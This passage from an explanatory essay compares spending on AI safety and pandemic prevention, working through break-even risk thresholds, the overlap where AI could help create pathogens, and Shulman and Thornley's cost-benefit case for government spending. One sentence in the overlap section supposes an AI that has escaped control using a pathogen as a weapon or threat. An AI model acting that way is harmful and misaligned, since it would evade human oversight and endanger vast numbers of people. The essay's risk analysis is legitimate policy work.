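This case assumes that AI safety work reduces risk. One commenter on the recruitment post said that an earlier Coefficient Giving grant to OpenAI looks "fairly terrible" in hindsight. If a grant has a 60% chance of removing a hundredth of the risk and a 40% chance of adding a hundredth, its expected effect is a fifth of what its supporters hope, which raises the break-even threshold from 3% to 15%. Pandemic research can also add risk, as when researchers make a virus more dangerous in order to study it. Ord prefers technologies such as clean indoor air partly because they help defenders without helping attackers.

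### Where the two overlap

AI could help someone make a pathogen that causes a pandemic. 80,000 Hours reports that AI models have outperformed most expert virologists on tests about complex laboratory work. Other models can propose proteins with chosen properties, though for now these models mostly help people who already have the skills. An AI that had escaped control could also use a pathogen as a weapon or a threat, which would take far fewer resources than a nuclear attack.

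Some defences work against a virus whether it came from a bat, a terrorist or an AI. Respirators protect their wearers, and metagenomic sequencing, which reads all the genetic material in a sewage sample or nasal swab, can detect a new virus without anyone knowing what to look for. Companies that make DNA to order can check what customers are buying and who they are, but not all do. AI companies can also train their models to refuse dangerous requests and limit access to the most capable biological models.

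The overlap can change the ranking. Return to the invented example and suppose that a tenth of the AI risk involves pathogens. If the pandemic programme also removes a hundredth of that tenth, it removes a thousandth of the whole AI risk on top of its original 0.03 points. The AI programme, which removes a five-hundredth, is then better only if

AI risk ÷ 500 > 0.03 percentage points + AI risk ÷ 1,000,

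which means an AI risk above 30% instead of 15%. If a fifth of the AI risk involved pathogens, the AI programme would never be better, however large the risk. But if both programmes removed a hundredth of their own risk, an overlap of a tenth would raise the threshold only from 3% to about 3.3%.

These results probably overstate the value of the pandemic programme. A terrorist who can't make a pathogen work may give up, but a capable AI could switch to another method, so blocking one route would reduce the risk by less than calculated. If the 3% pandemic risk already includes attacks by terrorists who use AI, analysts should not also count them in the AI risk.

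Timing affects which pandemic measures to choose. Fitting air filters in most of a country's buildings could take decades. A government that expects AI to make bioterrorism much easier within three years would do better to start with stockpiles, DNA screening and early detection.

### Paying for both

Shulman and Thornley argue that governments should spend much more on reducing the risks of AI catastrophe, pandemics, and nuclear war. They use the same cost-benefit analysis that the US government applies to road safety, and do not rely on the value of future generations.

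In "How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?", Shulman and Thornley define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. They combine Ord's estimates for AI and engineered pandemics with his 5% estimate for a full-scale nuclear war, which gives a risk of about 17% over a century, or 1.85% per decade. They propose measures that would cost less than $400 billion over ten years, and assume that these would lower the risk for the decade by at least 0.1 percentage points.

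With fewer than 9 billion people in the world, such a catastrophe would kill at least five-ninths of them. The measures would therefore lower each American's chance of dying by about 0.055 percentage points, saving about 181,500 of 330 million people in expectation. American officials value a life by what people pay to avoid small risks. If 10,000 people would each pay $700 to avoid a 1-in-10,000 chance of death, together they would pay $7 million to save one life. At that price, the lowest that the US Department of Transportation uses, the benefit is $1.27 trillion. Shulman and Thornley reduce this by 7% a year for ten years, because the benefit comes later than the cost, which leaves $646 billion. About $517 billion of that goes to Americans who are already alive.

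The argument's weak point is its assumption that the measures would lower the risk by 0.1 percentage points, about a twentieth of the total. Shulman and Thornley consider this a low bar but don't show that the measures would meet it. If the true risk were a hundredth of their estimate, no set of measures could lower it by that much. Their argument therefore works without precise probabilities, but only if the risk is fairly large. Only their separate calculation for pandemics like COVID-19 doesn't depend on this condition.

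Their budget is also little help in deciding which danger should come first. They itemise roughly $320 billion in costs, of which about $300 billion is for pandemics and at most $10 billion is for AI. At their valuation, the AI spending would pay for itself if it lowered the decade's risk by about 0.0015 percentage points, or 1 in 65,000. The pandemic spending would have to lower the risk by about 30 times as much if its only benefit were preventing a global catastrophe, but it would also prevent smaller pandemics.

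If measures against AI risk and measures against pandemic risk are both worth more than they cost, a government doesn't have to choose between them. It can borrow, raise taxes or cut something less useful, and fund more of each until the next measure would cost more than it's worth. The ranking still matters for things a government can't quickly buy more of, such as ministers' attention and experienced staff. It also matters for people choosing a career, though 80,000 Hours advises them to consider their own skills too, and thinks a trained biologist may do more good working on pandemics even if AI is the greater danger.
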